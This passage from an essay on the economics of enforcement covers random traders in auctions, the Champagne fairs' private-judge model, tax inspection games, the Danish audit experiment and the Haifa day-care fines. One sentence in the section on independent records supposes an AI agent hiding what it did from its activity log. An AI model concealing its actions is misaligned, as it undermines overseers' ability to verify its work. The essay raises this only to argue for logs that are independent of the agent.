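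Becker's argument doesn't explain where the prices come from. According to *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009), the economist Israel Kirzner objected at the time that Becker hadn't got rid of rationality, because his consumers still took prices as given. Sunder describes the 1993 experiment as combining Becker's random choice with the double auction. The experiment partly answers Kirzner's objection, since the traders' own bids and asks produce the prices.

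### Do the prices come out right?

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in the constrained market converge towards the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. Their explanation was that buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade first, which narrows the range of later prices. In the market of six, the most likely first trade is between the buyer with a value of 100 and the seller with a cost of 30, at any price from 30 to 100. After that, the only possible trade is between the buyer with a value of 80 and the seller with a cost of 50, so the price must be within the equilibrium range of 50 to 80.

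Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, objected that the average price comes close to equilibrium only under some supply and demand conditions, roughly when the two curves are equally steep. It is easy to see how this could fail. If ten sellers all have a cost of 50 and only five buyers want a unit, competition should drive the price down to 50. Random traders can't trade below 50 and usually trade above it, so their average price has to be too high. (People can miss the mark in such a market too. In an early experiment by Vernon Smith with a flat supply curve, human traders settled at a stable price above the predicted one.)

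Othman (2008) calls Cliff and Bruten's probability analysis flawed, but the case against convergence doesn't depend on it. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, compared the spread of prices directly and found that the standard deviation within a typical trading period was 8.53 for constrained random traders and 1.70 for people. The random traders' spread tends to narrow during a period, but it widens again when the next period begins with fresh units, because these traders don't learn.

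The efficiency result still holds despite this objection, and Cliff and Bruten accept that the market mechanism plays a major part in it. Efficiency depends on who trades, and the right people can still trade at a price away from equilibrium. If ten sellers each have a cost of 50 and all the buyers have the same value, any five sales at any permitted price are fully efficient. But the price determines each trader's profit, which may be 5 or 45 from the same sale, depending on luck. Cliff and Bruten gave random traders a simple learning rule that adjusts their profit margins in response to what others bid and accept. In some markets, this brought individual profits about ten times closer to their equilibrium levels. So a market can produce a large total gain without intelligent traders, but dividing that gain fairly or predictably seems to require some learning.

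### Preventing a breach and penalising one

The inspector's fine of 100 makes breaking the rule expensive but still possible, whereas Gode and Sunder's software makes it impossible. Similarly, when a customer runs out of money, a bank can let the payment through and charge a fee, or it can decline the card.

The difference matters most for agents that don't weigh up consequences. Suppose the software let every bid in the market of six go through, and fined traders 1,000 for each trade they made at a loss. The deterrence condition would hold easily, because the software would catch every breach and the fine would far exceed anything a trader could gain. Yet the random traders would bid as before, all six would trade, and the total gain would stay at 30. But a ban that the software enforces works on any agent that can't get round the software.

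But prevention demands much more of the enforcer. An inspector can check one delivery in ten after the fact, whereas the software has to check every price before it enters the market, and it needs each trader's private value or cost to do so. Gode and Sunder's software had this information because the experimenters had assigned the values and costs. There was also no incentive to skip checks, since each took almost no computing time and the program had no stake in the outcome.

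Outside a laboratory, these conditions rarely hold. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that an exchange can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, which is the kind of limit that Becker's households faced. But it has no reason to stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, and no way to do it. It would have to question her about her values, search her for extra money and confiscate what it found, and she could still lie. They conclude that the ban on losses is a minimal form of rationality that Gode and Sunder built into the traders, not a market rule, and that Gode and Sunder were therefore wrong to credit the market alone with the result.

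This criticism seems largely right, and Sunder comes close to accepting it in a later account, which assumes traders who "have the judgment to avoid losses". Still, the experiment shows that a little judgment is enough. A trader needs to know its own value or cost and refuse any worse price, but it can ignore everyone else's motives.

Ordinary traders would follow this rule without enforcement because breaking it costs them money, so their g in the deterrence condition is negative. The ban protects random traders from their own mistakes, whereas most rules that need enforcing forbid something that benefits the person who does it. A self-interested trader would also not choose to bid at random. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to train programs to trade against zero-intelligence strategies, and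 the programs found more profitable ways to trade.

The random traders never try to evade the rule. They don't misreport their values, look for faults in the software or make side deals, so the experiment can't show whether the ban would hold against an agent that did. For example, an employee who buys with her firm's money can gain by overpaying if the seller secretly pays her. If the unit is worth 20 to the firm, she can report a value of 200, and the software will accept her bids above 20.

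## The private judges of the Champagne fairs

Unlike Gode and Sunder's random traders, a medieval merchant could break the rules. He could sell bad cloth, or promise a delivery he never meant to make, and be in another country before the buyer found out. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how trade between strangers could have grown when no state could reach a merchant who had left. In their model, a judge cannot make anyone pay and only keeps a record of who owes damages. They took the idea partly from the fairs of Champagne, now in north-eastern France, where Flemish and French traders sold cloth and wool to Italian and Provençal merchants who brought spices and luxuries.

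### Reputation among strangers

Each trade in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented figures, two traders who are both honest earn 100 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 300, and the partner loses 200. If both cheat, neither earns anything, just as if they had not traded. There is no known last trade, and traders care a little less about the future than about the present, so 100 from the next trade is worth 90 today, 100 from the one after is worth 81, and so on. All the traders are selfish, and they all know this.

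Two traders who met repeatedly could keep each other honest by playing tit-for-tat. Milgrom and colleagues prove that a whole community can do this even if no two members ever meet twice, as long as everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. A cheat's next trading partner cheats him in return, and the cheat regains his good standing if he deals honestly in that trade. Cheating gained him 200, but in the next trade he loses 200 when he could have earned 100. That difference of 300 is worth 270 today, which is more than the 200 he gained, so he would have done better to stay honest.

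If traders know only what happened in their own trades, a trader's conduct has no effect on how later partners treat him, and in every equilibrium everyone always cheats. Honest trade fails here because traders can't easily find out about each other, not because partners never meet again.

An outsider who learns that a merchant cheated his last partner also cannot tell from that alone whether the merchant was committing an offence or punishing one. The outsider needs to know what that partner had done before. Milgrom and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Michihiro Kandori that traders in this kind of game need to know at least two periods of each partner's history.

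### What the judge does

The judge in the model replaces these inquiries with a fixed procedure:

1. Before trading, either trader may pay the judge 20 to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Both traders learn who has asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who asked in step 1 may appeal to the judge, which costs 50.
4. If the judge finds that one trader cheated an honest partner, he awards the victim damages, here 150.
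5. The cheat pays or refuses. Moving wealth between distant places is expensive, so suppose that half of it disappears on the way and paying 150 costs him 300.
6. If he refuses, the judge enters the debt in a permanent record.

Milgrom and colleagues propose a strategy for this game. A trader who owes nothing asks the judge about every partner, and deals honestly if both have asked and neither has a debt on record. He appeals if his partner cheats him, and pays if the judge finds against him. If his partner has a debt on record or hasn't asked, he cheats, or in effect refuses to trade.

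If everyone does this, a cheat who refuses to pay never makes another profitable trade. He gives up F, the value today of all his future trade:

F = (H − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) = (100 − 20) × 0.9 / 0.1 = 720

Here H is the profit from an honest trade, Q is the fee for asking, and δ is the value today of one coin from the next trade. Each step of the strategy is worth taking if four conditions hold. In the table, g is the gain from cheating, J is the damages the victim receives, D is the cheat's cost of paying them, and C is the cost of an appeal.

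| Decision | Condition | With these figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the partner | Q ≤ H | 20 ≤ 100 |
| Deal honestly | D ≥ g | 300 ≥ 200 |
| Appeal against a cheat | J ≥ C | 150 ≥ 50 |
| Pay the damages | D ≤ F | 300 ≤ 720 |

A trader who doesn't ask the judge about his partner can't appeal, so his partner will cheat him. He therefore asks whenever the fee is less than the profit from an honest trade. His partner deals honestly because cheating would gain him 200 and then cost him 300. This is the deterrence condition with p equal to 1, since every victim appeals and the judge in the model is always right. A victim appeals because it costs him 50 and brings in 150. He still loses 120 overall, but the loss from being cheated has already happened and doesn't affect his choice. The cheat pays the 300 because refusing would lose him future trade worth 720.

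The damages must cost the cheat at least 200, since otherwise cheating is profitable, and at most 720, since above that he will walk away rather than pay. Because half of every payment is lost, the judge can set J anywhere from 100 to 360. The upper limit stops the judge from making up for poor detection with larger penalties. If the judge recognised only one valid complaint in four, even a penalty of 720 would cost a cheat just 180 on average, which is less than the 200 he gains.

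The system also fails if trade is too rare or justice too expensive. If the next trade were worth only 60% of today's, F would drop to 120, and no award would be both large enough to deter cheating and small enough that a cheat would pay it. If an appeal cost 400, victims would need damages of at least 400, which would cost the cheat 800. He would refuse to pay, so nobody would appeal. But the system can work under fairly bad conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, asking costs a third of the honest profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of every payment is lost. Honest trade still holds if δ is at least 0.9.

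Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so nobody appeals or pays damages. The only running cost is the fee, which reduces what each trader earns per trade from 100 to 80.

### How little a trader has to know

A trader learns only whether his partner has an unpaid judgment. He needs no prior about honest and opportunistic types, and he never has to apply Bayes' rule to his partner's character. In *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a legal scholar's reassessment of the paper, Almendares (2025) considers this the original paper's key result, that traders need to be adequately but not completely informed. Almendares compares the judge's record with a blockchain such as Bitcoin's, which also solves the information problem, but does so by showing everybody the whole history of transactions, far more information than traders need.

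Because the record lists debts rather than offences, a cheat who pays returns to the same position as a trader who never cheated. In the lending game, a borrower could never repair a default, because it revealed his type. The merchants at the fairs already assume that everyone is an opportunist, so they learn nothing new from an old offence. They only need to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, because a trader who has one no longer has a good reputation to lose.

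The procedure also gives traders a selfish reason to check their partners' records. Each check helps deter cheating across the whole community, but the trader who pays for it would gain little from that deterrence himself and might prefer to save the fee. Milgrom and colleagues' judge therefore hears appeals only from traders who have asked about their partner's record, so the fee that buys a trader his own protection also supports the boycott.

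All of this depends on the record following the trader. If a merchant could return under a new name for less than 200, he could cheat, drop the old name and come out ahead without ever paying. Almendares notes that aliases can build reputations of their own, as brands and eBay sellers do, but these reputations deter cheating only if a name takes time or money to establish.

### When the judge takes bribes

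Milgrom and colleagues extend their model to include a dishonest judge. He can threaten to report a false debt against a trader with a clean record unless the trader pays him. The trader can't expose him, because the other merchants can't check the story.

In the equilibrium, traders refuse to pay the judge bribes. A trader who pays once expects the judge to demand as much as he can bear before every later trade. His good name is then worth nothing to him, so he might as well cheat his next partner and ignore the judgment. That earns him at most 300 − 20 = 280, minus the bribe. If he refuses to pay and sits out one trade, he earns nothing today but keeps future trade worth 720. The judge then gets no bribe and loses his fee, so he does better not to ask for a bribe.

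This works only if a trader's gain from one last act of cheating is no more than the value of his future trade, which is a stricter requirement than the conditions in the table. Milgrom and colleagues list three sets of sample figures for which the system works with an honest judge. None of the three meets this requirement, so in those markets a trader would pay a small enough bribe.

The model needs no second judge to watch the first, because the judge earns his living from the people he might extort. But the proof covers only one form of corruption. A debtor could also pay the judge to hide a real debt, cheat a new partner for 280 and share the proceeds, whereas an honest judge earns at most the 40 that two traders pay in fees. Milgrom and colleagues thought that this would probably be the hardest kind of bribe to prevent, and they didn't solve it. (Pollution auditors in the Indian state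 of Gujarat have faced a similar temptation.)

### Are institutions rules or equilibria?

Milgrom and colleagues prove that following the procedure is a sequential equilibrium, a stricter relative of the perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE). The hidden information is other traders' past conduct instead of their type. The proof therefore has to specify what a trader believes about that conduct, and it assumes he thinks everyone has followed the procedure except where he has seen otherwise. The judge and his record are thus an institution in North's sense, and the conduct they support is an equilibrium in a game with hidden information.

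The same game has a much worse equilibrium, in which nobody asks the judge about a partner's record, everybody cheats and nobody would pay a judgment. A trader who expects this would waste 20 by asking. The judge, the fees and the record are the same in both equilibria, and only the traders' expectations differ. This makes the model a useful test case in a long dispute about what institutions are.

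North defined institutions as the rules of the game. According to Shepsle, North took the rules as given and looked for the equilibria that arise when people with particular preferences obey them. The economist Andrew Schotter and the political scientist Randall Calvert instead treated the rules as part of the equilibrium of a larger game. On this view, a rule that nobody has a reason to follow isn't an institution. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) quotes Schotter's definition of institutions as "regularities in behaviour which are agreed to by all members of a society".

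Enforcement is a difficulty for North's view. Wallis (2019), an economist who had worked with North, calls the enforcement of informal rules a major puzzle, which game theorists addressed by showing how expectations about other people's behaviour constrain each person's choices. Some formal rules have no effect. Hindriks and Guala cite a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers and was still formally in force in 2010. They also describe American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour where the police tolerate speeds up to about 75, so a visitor watching the traffic would conclude that the limit was 75.

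Not every equilibrium is an institution. If two strangers play the prisoner's dilemma once, mutual defection is an equilibrium, but hardly anyone would call it an institution. Hindriks and Guala argue that this is because each player defects whatever the other does, so there is nothing to coordinate.

Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions: Rules or Equilibria?*, consider the two views complementary. The rules view is useful for explaining how a society ends up with one set of rules instead of another, usually through bargaining among people who want rules that suit themselves. The equilibrium view explains why anyone follows them. Americans drive on the right because they expect others to do so and don't want to crash. A law telling women to drive on the right and men on the left would be as easy to write down, but nobody would want to obey it. A written rule can help people settle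 on one equilibrium, but Greif and Kingston argue that people ultimately respond to what they expect others to do, including the police and the courts.

Hindriks and Guala go further and combine the two in a single definition, *rules-in-equilibrium*. They imagine two people who could each use a piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get nothing. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both stay away, they get 1 each. Under the rule "whoever came first uses it", each knows what to do, and a latecomer who ignored the rule would get 0 instead of 1, so neither wants to break it. If each comes first half the time, both average 1.5. Neither could count on that by always using the land or always staying away, so the rule adds something to the incentives. *From Firms to Computation* reports that Aoki also wanted to reconcile the two views.

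The combined definition fits the merchants well. They needed the record to know whom to boycott, but they would have ignored it without the right expectations. Like the buyer who relied on an inspector, they needed beliefs about what would happen to cheats, and a stranger could learn these from the rules of the fair.

Greif and Kingston also criticize North's approach for treating enforcement as an added cost, which makes it easy to overlook why the enforcers act as they do. This matters because the judge who takes bribes charges the traders no more in official fees than an honest one, so comparing fees would not reveal the difference between them.

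### Who enforced contracts at the fairs?

Milgrom and colleagues' historical illustration depends on what happened in Champagne, though their theorem does not. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the evidence and found no private judges there. The fairs were held six times a year in four towns and lasted about six weeks each, forming an almost continuous market. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1170s they had also appointed officials called fair-wardens to oversee the fairs. By the 1260s these wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Litigants could appeal their decisions to higher state courts.

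Merchants also had a choice of courts. Three of the four towns had municipal courts for at least part of the period, and foreign merchants sometimes chose these over the count's courts. The church also ran tribunals. The one at the priory of St Ayoul in Provins had jurisdiction for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on the seventh. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition for cases gave the courts good reason to judge fairly.

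They also reject the idea that merchants had created their own common legal code, the "law merchant" of the 1990 paper's subtitle. Legal historians have found no universally accepted set of merchant rules in medieval Europe. In a later article, *The Medieval Law Merchant*, the law professor Kadens similarly concludes that medieval commerce left little room for a specialised law and that merchants had little need of one.

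After about 1260, when a debtor had left the fairs, the wardens wrote to the authorities in the town where he was living and asked them to make him pay or send him back. After at least three letters, they could threaten to ban that town's merchants from the fairs. In 1299, for instance, they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt of 1,600 livres. When he replied that there was no debt, they threatened to ban London's merchants rather than Florence's, because London's courts had failed to enforce the claim. The procedure was slow and often ineffective. Officials in London put the wardens off for seven years, and those in Florence once replied that they were too busy.

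Edwards and Ogilvie found no case before 1260 in which the wardens used such a ban to enforce an ordinary commercial contract, though the fairs had by then flourished for about eighty years. They suggest that debtors paid in those years because a merchant who absconded could never safely return, and losing the trade at the fairs would have cost him more than he owed. This is very close to the last condition in the table, D ≤ F, but in the model other merchants shut the debtor out, while in Edwards and Ogilvie's account he stays away because a court would seize him. If a court can do that, merchants don't need to ask about each other's debts.

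Milgrom and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They allowed that the judge might be a local official, and suggested that the lord of Champagne could appoint honest judges and tax transactions. They acknowledged that merchants at the fairs didn't have to ask about each other before trading, because the fairs controlled who came in and a merchant could assume that anyone he met there had paid any judgment against him. They also called the model a stylization, not set in a particular place or time. But elsewhere in the paper they described merchant law as the work of private judges from the commercial ranks, and Edwards and Ogilvie show that many later writers took the fairs as proof that trade could do without public courts. The fairs don't prove that, but they are compatible with the more modest claim that wanting to come back helped keep merchants honest.

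Milgrom, North and Weingast don't seem to have published a direct reply. In *The Maghribi traders*, Avner Greif answered the same two critics about a different group of medieval merchants, and defended the view that private institutions can support sophisticated trade without state coercion. *One More Time With Feeling* defends private commercial law more generally against the objection that it always depends on the threat of state enforcement. Neither work shows that the Champagne fairs relied on private judges.

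An account of the public courts must also explain why the enforcer does its job. The counts earned large revenues from the fairs, which gave them a reason to protect everyone who came. When some Piacenzans robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation. In 1285 Champagne passed to King Philip IV of France, who wanted money and was soon at war with Flanders. In January 1297 his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the royal treasury. Yearly tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and to 1,760 by about 1310.

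Edwards and Ogilvie blame these policies for the start of the decline, though they think war across Europe later made it irreversible. The king's treatment of the Italians resembles the extortion in Milgrom and colleagues' model, where a trader who pays once has to expect further demands. In 1291 he arrested the Italian merchants in France and released them in return for large payments. They had to pay again in 1292, 1295, 1297, 1303 and 1311, and the last important group left the fairs in 1350.

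## Tax audits and how much checking is enough

The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model had two advantages over a tax office. Victims brought him their cases, and traders paid him for each search of his records. When a plumber leaves a cash job off his tax return, no victim complains, so the office finds out only if it pays for an audit. If everyone has reported honestly, audits recover nothing, and the office would rather not pay for them.

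### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem as the inspection game since the 1960s, at first for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also describes uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. In the simplest version, a taxpayer files either a true or a false return, and the tax office decides whether to audit it without knowing which it is. An audit always exposes a false return.

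Cheating gains the taxpayer 10, and getting caught costs him 100. An audit costs the office 5, and catching a cheat is worth 50 more to the office than missing him. If it misses him, it loses 10 in tax. The payoffs are then as follows, with the taxpayer's first:

| | Office audits | Office doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer is honest | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |
| Taxpayer cheats | −90, 35 | 10, −10 |

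If the office never audited, every taxpayer would cheat, and audits would become well worth their cost. If it audited every return, nobody would cheat, and it would be wasting 5 each time. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the general result, which is that the game has a single Nash equilibrium and that both inspections and violations happen some of the time in it. With an audit rate q and a cheating rate c, each side has to be indifferent:

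q × 100 = 10, so q = 10%

c × 50 = 5, so c = 10%

The first line is the deterrence condition at its break-even point. The second is the same calculation for the office, for which an audit that costs 5 is worthwhile only if the chance of catching someone is at least one in ten. One return in ten is therefore false, and the office audits one in ten. Since it can't tell which returns are false, it misses nine out of ten cheats.

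This can happen even if taxpayers don't toss coins. Suppose the gain from cheating varies evenly across the population, from 0 to 20, and each person cheats if his own gain is more than the expected loss. The office still needs one false return in ten to make auditing worthwhile, so it settles on an audit rate of 18%, at which only the tenth of taxpayers with the most to gain cheat. Some people then always cheat and others never do, even though they all reason the same way.

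### Why a bigger fine may not reduce cheating

Suppose the government doubles the penalty, so that getting caught costs 200. At first nobody cheats. The office notices that its audits find nothing and cuts back, until at a rate of 5% cheating is worth trying again. Cheating then climbs back to 10%, because audits don't pay for themselves below that. The table shows what happens to both rates when one figure changes at a time:

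| Change | Audit rate | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Getting caught costs 200 | 5% | 10% |
| Cheating gains 20 | 20% | 10% |
| An audit costs 2.5 | 10% | 5% |
| Catching a cheat is worth 100 | 10% | 5% |
| Audits miss half of all false returns | 20% | 20% |

The taxpayer's payoffs determine the audit rate, and the office's payoffs determine the cheating rate. In the lending game, too, the borrower's payoffs determined how often lenders lent. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, applied this point to law enforcement. Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to go out by looking at the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on her decision, but a driver who wants to speed faces police who respond to how many drivers speed. Treating the second problem like the first is what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

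With the larger penalty, the office spends 0.25 less per return on audits but loses the same amount by catching half as many cheats, so it saves no money overall.

*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats this paradox as a threat to deterrence policy and tries to resolve it with evolutionary game theory, where successful behaviour spreads through a population. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects that the two sides' payoffs aren't independent, especially in tax evasion. This seems right, since a treasury usually collects the fines. If the extra 100 goes to the office, catching a cheat is worth 150 and the cheating rate falls from 10% to 3.3%. The inspector in *Inspection and crime prevention* also receives the fine. So the paradox holds exactly only when the penalty hurts the offender without benefiting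 the enforcer, as a prison sentence does.

### What commitment changes

Suppose a law obliges the office to audit 11% of returns, chosen at random, whatever it expects to find. Cheating then costs 11 on average and gains 10, so nobody in the model cheats. The audit rate has risen by one percentage point, and the cheating rate has dropped from 10% to zero.

The office is also better off. With the law, it spends 0.55 per return on audits and loses no tax. Without the law, its expected loss was 1 per return. It was indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so it did as well as if it had never audited and had lost 10 on one return in ten.

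But once the honest returns have come in, each audit costs 5 and finds nothing, so the office would rather skip it. If the office is free to do so, taxpayers can foresee that it will, and the game goes back to 10% audits and 10% cheating. The law stops the office from abandoning its plan without changing any of the payoffs in the first table. This is the clearest formal difference between an equilibrium with a binding rule and one without.

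Commitment can work even if the inspector checks no more often than he would without it. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other player can count his visits. If the inspector can commit to the probabilities he would have used in equilibrium without commitment, the other player obeys the law as long as any inspections remain. (At exactly 10% the taxpayer is indifferent, which is why the example uses 11%.) After the last inspection, there is no chance of being checked, so nothing deters a violation. A tax office that announced a fixed number of audits for the year would have the same problem if taxpayers could tell when it had used them up.

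In game theory, a *Stackelberg leader* is a player who moves first and can't take the move back. *Audit Games* (2013) applies the idea to a hospital deciding which employee accesses to patient records to investigate. The hospital does better by committing to an audit policy than it would in any Nash equilibrium, and it can publish the policy without weakening its security. A tax office can likewise publish its audit rate, as long as nobody knows in advance which returns it will pick.

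The tax office also needs to publish its audit rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies people who game an automated decision, finds that a simple threshold like the deterrence condition holds when the auditor commits to an audit rate and people can observe it. Otherwise, people respond to their own estimate of the rate, which the paper assumes is no higher than the true one. In the example, an office that audits 11% of returns while taxpayers believe it audits 8% pays for the audits but deters nobody.

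Under a binding rule, larger penalties allow fewer audits, as most people expect. If getting caught costs 200, the law can lower the audit rate to just over 5% and still deter everyone at half the cost. This has limits because real audits sometimes accuse honest people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* warns that false positives and audit costs reduce the benefit of auditing and can lead to excessive penalties.

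In practice, something has to commit the office to auditing, such as a statute, a computer that draws the cases, or a separate department whose budget depends on how many audits it completes. The prospect of later losses may also be enough. Suppose that an office which skips its audits saves 0.55 per return this year, but that taxpayers find out and never trust it again. It then loses 1 per return in every later year instead of 0.55. If next year's money is worth 90% of this year's, the extra 0.45 a year adds up to about 4 today, far more than the 0.55 saved, so the office keeps auditing. The same holds as long as next year's money is worth more than 55% of this year's. This relies on taxpayers learning that the audits have stopped, which they can't do if the office doesn't publish what it does.

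A tax office funded by fines may prefer to commit to a different audit rate. If missing a cheat cost it only 3, and catching one was still worth 50 more than missing one, it could announce a rate just below 10%, let everyone cheat and make about 1.5 per return, whereas deterring everyone would cost it 0.5 per return. A town follows a similar logic if it places speed cameras where they catch the most drivers rather than where they prevent the most accidents.

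### Checking only the bad news

A random audit treats every return alike, even though people don't lie to pay more tax. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out what this implies for contracts. In *costly state verification*, only one party sees the outcome, and proving it to the other costs money.

Suppose a firm borrows money for a project, and the lender can't see what the project earned without checking. If the repayment depended on an unchecked claim, the firm would claim whichever result required the lowest payment. So the payment has to be the same for every claim that isn't checked, say 60. A firm that earned 150 pays 60, as does a firm that earned 70. A firm that earned 40 asks for verification, which uses up some of the money, and the lender receives less than 60. This is an ordinary loan with bankruptcy. The same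 reasoning also accounts for insurance deductibles, since it isn't worth paying to verify small losses.

Townsend's parties also make a commitment when they agree beforehand on when verification will take place. Once a firm has truthfully reported a bad year, the lender learns nothing new from checking, and both would rather save the cost. But if they could skip the check, firms that had good years would report bad ones. Townsend also showed that verifying bad reports only some of the time can leave both parties better off than always verifying them, and he called this a major criticism of his own simpler scheme. A tax office can use both ideas by committing to audit a random share of the returns with surprisingly low reported income.

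### What the Danish experiment found

In all these models, taxpayers cheat whenever cheating pays. To test how real taxpayers behave, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran a field experiment with more than 40,000 people in Denmark. In the first year, they randomly chose half for a thorough audit and exempted the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said that the recipient's return would certainly be audited, and others that half of those in the recipient's group would be.

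The audits showed how much people had evaded before anyone threatened them. Evasion was well under 1% on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the tax office, and roughly 40% on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so the overall rate was only around 2%. Auditors can find only evasion that leaves some trace, so the true rate for self-reported income is probably higher.

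The letters and an audit the year before each led people to declare more self-reported income, and threatening a certain audit had a larger effect than threatening a 50% chance of one. Neither the letters nor the earlier audit affected third-party reported income. The deterrence condition predicts this, because taxpayers already expected the office to notice if they left out their wages, so a letter could add little.

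The results suggest that Danes are mostly unable to cheat on their taxes, rather than unwilling. The comparison between the two kinds of income isn't conclusive by itself, because plumbers and shopkeepers, who have more self-reported income than nurses, might also differ from them in character. But Kleven and colleagues assigned the letters at random, so a difference in character can't explain the letters' effect. The results also don't show that everyone is an opportunist, since Danes declared more than half of their self-reported income even though much of it would have been hard to trace.

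### Why independent records do more than extra audits

A tax office could try to get the same compliance on a plumber's cash jobs as on a nurse's wages by auditing more, but in the example, auditing all one million returns would cost 5 million. If employers report the wages they pay, a computer can check every return against those figures for perhaps 0.01 each, or 10,000 in total. A false return is then almost certain to be detected, so the penalty only has to be more than the gain of 10, rather than ten times that gain.

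Independent records also make it much easier for the office to carry out the checks it has promised. In the inspection game, the office checks only if the cheating rate is at least the cost of a check divided by the value of a catch. If an audit costs 5 and a catch is worth 50, at least one return in ten must be false before the office will audit. If comparing a return with independent records costs 0.01, the threshold falls to one in 5,000. The office is therefore willing to keep checking even when almost everyone is honest, and hardly needs a law to make it do so. Extra audits raise p, but the office still has no incentive to carry them out once cheating falls below one return in ten.

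The employer also has to report the truth. An employer and a worker could agree to understate the wage and share the tax they save, and in a small business that pays in cash they may well do so. This is harder in a larger firm. The firm deducts wages from its taxable profits, so understating wages raises its own tax bill, and it needs accurate payroll records to run the business. It would also have to trust every employee who knew about it to keep quiet. The record is useful because the person who keeps it has little to gain from the taxpayer's lie. An AI agent's activity log would need to be independent of the agent in the same way, particularly if the agent can hide what it did.

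Third-party records work less well for income that no other organisation has a reason to write down, such as tips, cash payments for repairs and private sales. For this income, the tax office still faces the ordinary inspection game, in which it has to pay for audits and commit to carrying them out.

### Can a fine make people behave worse?

So far, penalties have at worst had no effect. Some economists and psychologists argue that a penalty can do harm by displacing people's willingness to comply for other reasons, which they call *crowding out*. The best-known evidence comes from a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the study, which ran for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly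 chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

The average number of late pick-ups per centre and week was:

| | Before the fine | With the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
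| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness in the first group roughly doubled and stayed high even after the fine was removed. Weak detection can't explain this, because the teachers wrote down who came late and parents knew they would have to pay. The fine was low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels that an hour of babysitting cost. That explains why many parents kept coming late, but not why more of them did so than before the fine.

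Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The first is a model with types, much like the lending game. Some owners are mild and can only impose a fine, while others are severe and would expel a child. Parents don't know which type they are dealing with, so they avoid being late too often. When an owner introduces a small fine, parents conclude that she is mild and will do nothing worse. Withdrawing the fine doesn't restore their doubt, so they keep coming late. The fine replaced an uncertain but possibly large S with a small, certain one. This explanation doesn't require any change in parents' willingness to comply.

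The second explanation is a change in social norms. Parents may have seen a teacher who waited as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once the wait had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked without feeling guilty. To explain the weeks after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing a norm for each fact isn't ideal. They find some support in another of their experiments, where students who received a tenth of a shekel for each intelligence-test question they answered correctly did worse than students offered no extra money.

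Later laboratory work has found effects of both kinds. *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2020) cites several of the main studies. In a 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, one player entrusted money to another and could threaten a fine if too little came back. Recipients returned less when the first player made the threat, and returned the most when he could have made it but chose not to. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that many people gave less to a partner who forced them to give a minimum than to one who did not. Roberto Galbiati and two colleagues found support for the information explanation. In their study, a sanction was sometimes introduced by someone who had seen how little effort other players were making. Cooperative players then took the sanction as bad news about the others, and it no longer encouraged them.

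Other evidence suggests that fines usually deter. In an online survey about the day-care situation, a fine made people less willing to come late, and they returned to their original answers once it was removed. A second survey, about declaring income, gave the same result, with little sign that the fine had displaced social motives. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, so this doesn't refute the Haifa result, but it makes that result look less general.

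A French city later fined parents who collected their children late from its day-care centres, and after a year lateness had fallen. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The city had also involved parents in designing the scheme, and explained that the fine was a response to the trouble lateness caused staff. Under either of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations, this should work better than a bulletin-board note announcing a charge of 10 shekels. Parents knew that harsher penalties could follow, and the city had given them no reason to see lateness as a service they could buy.

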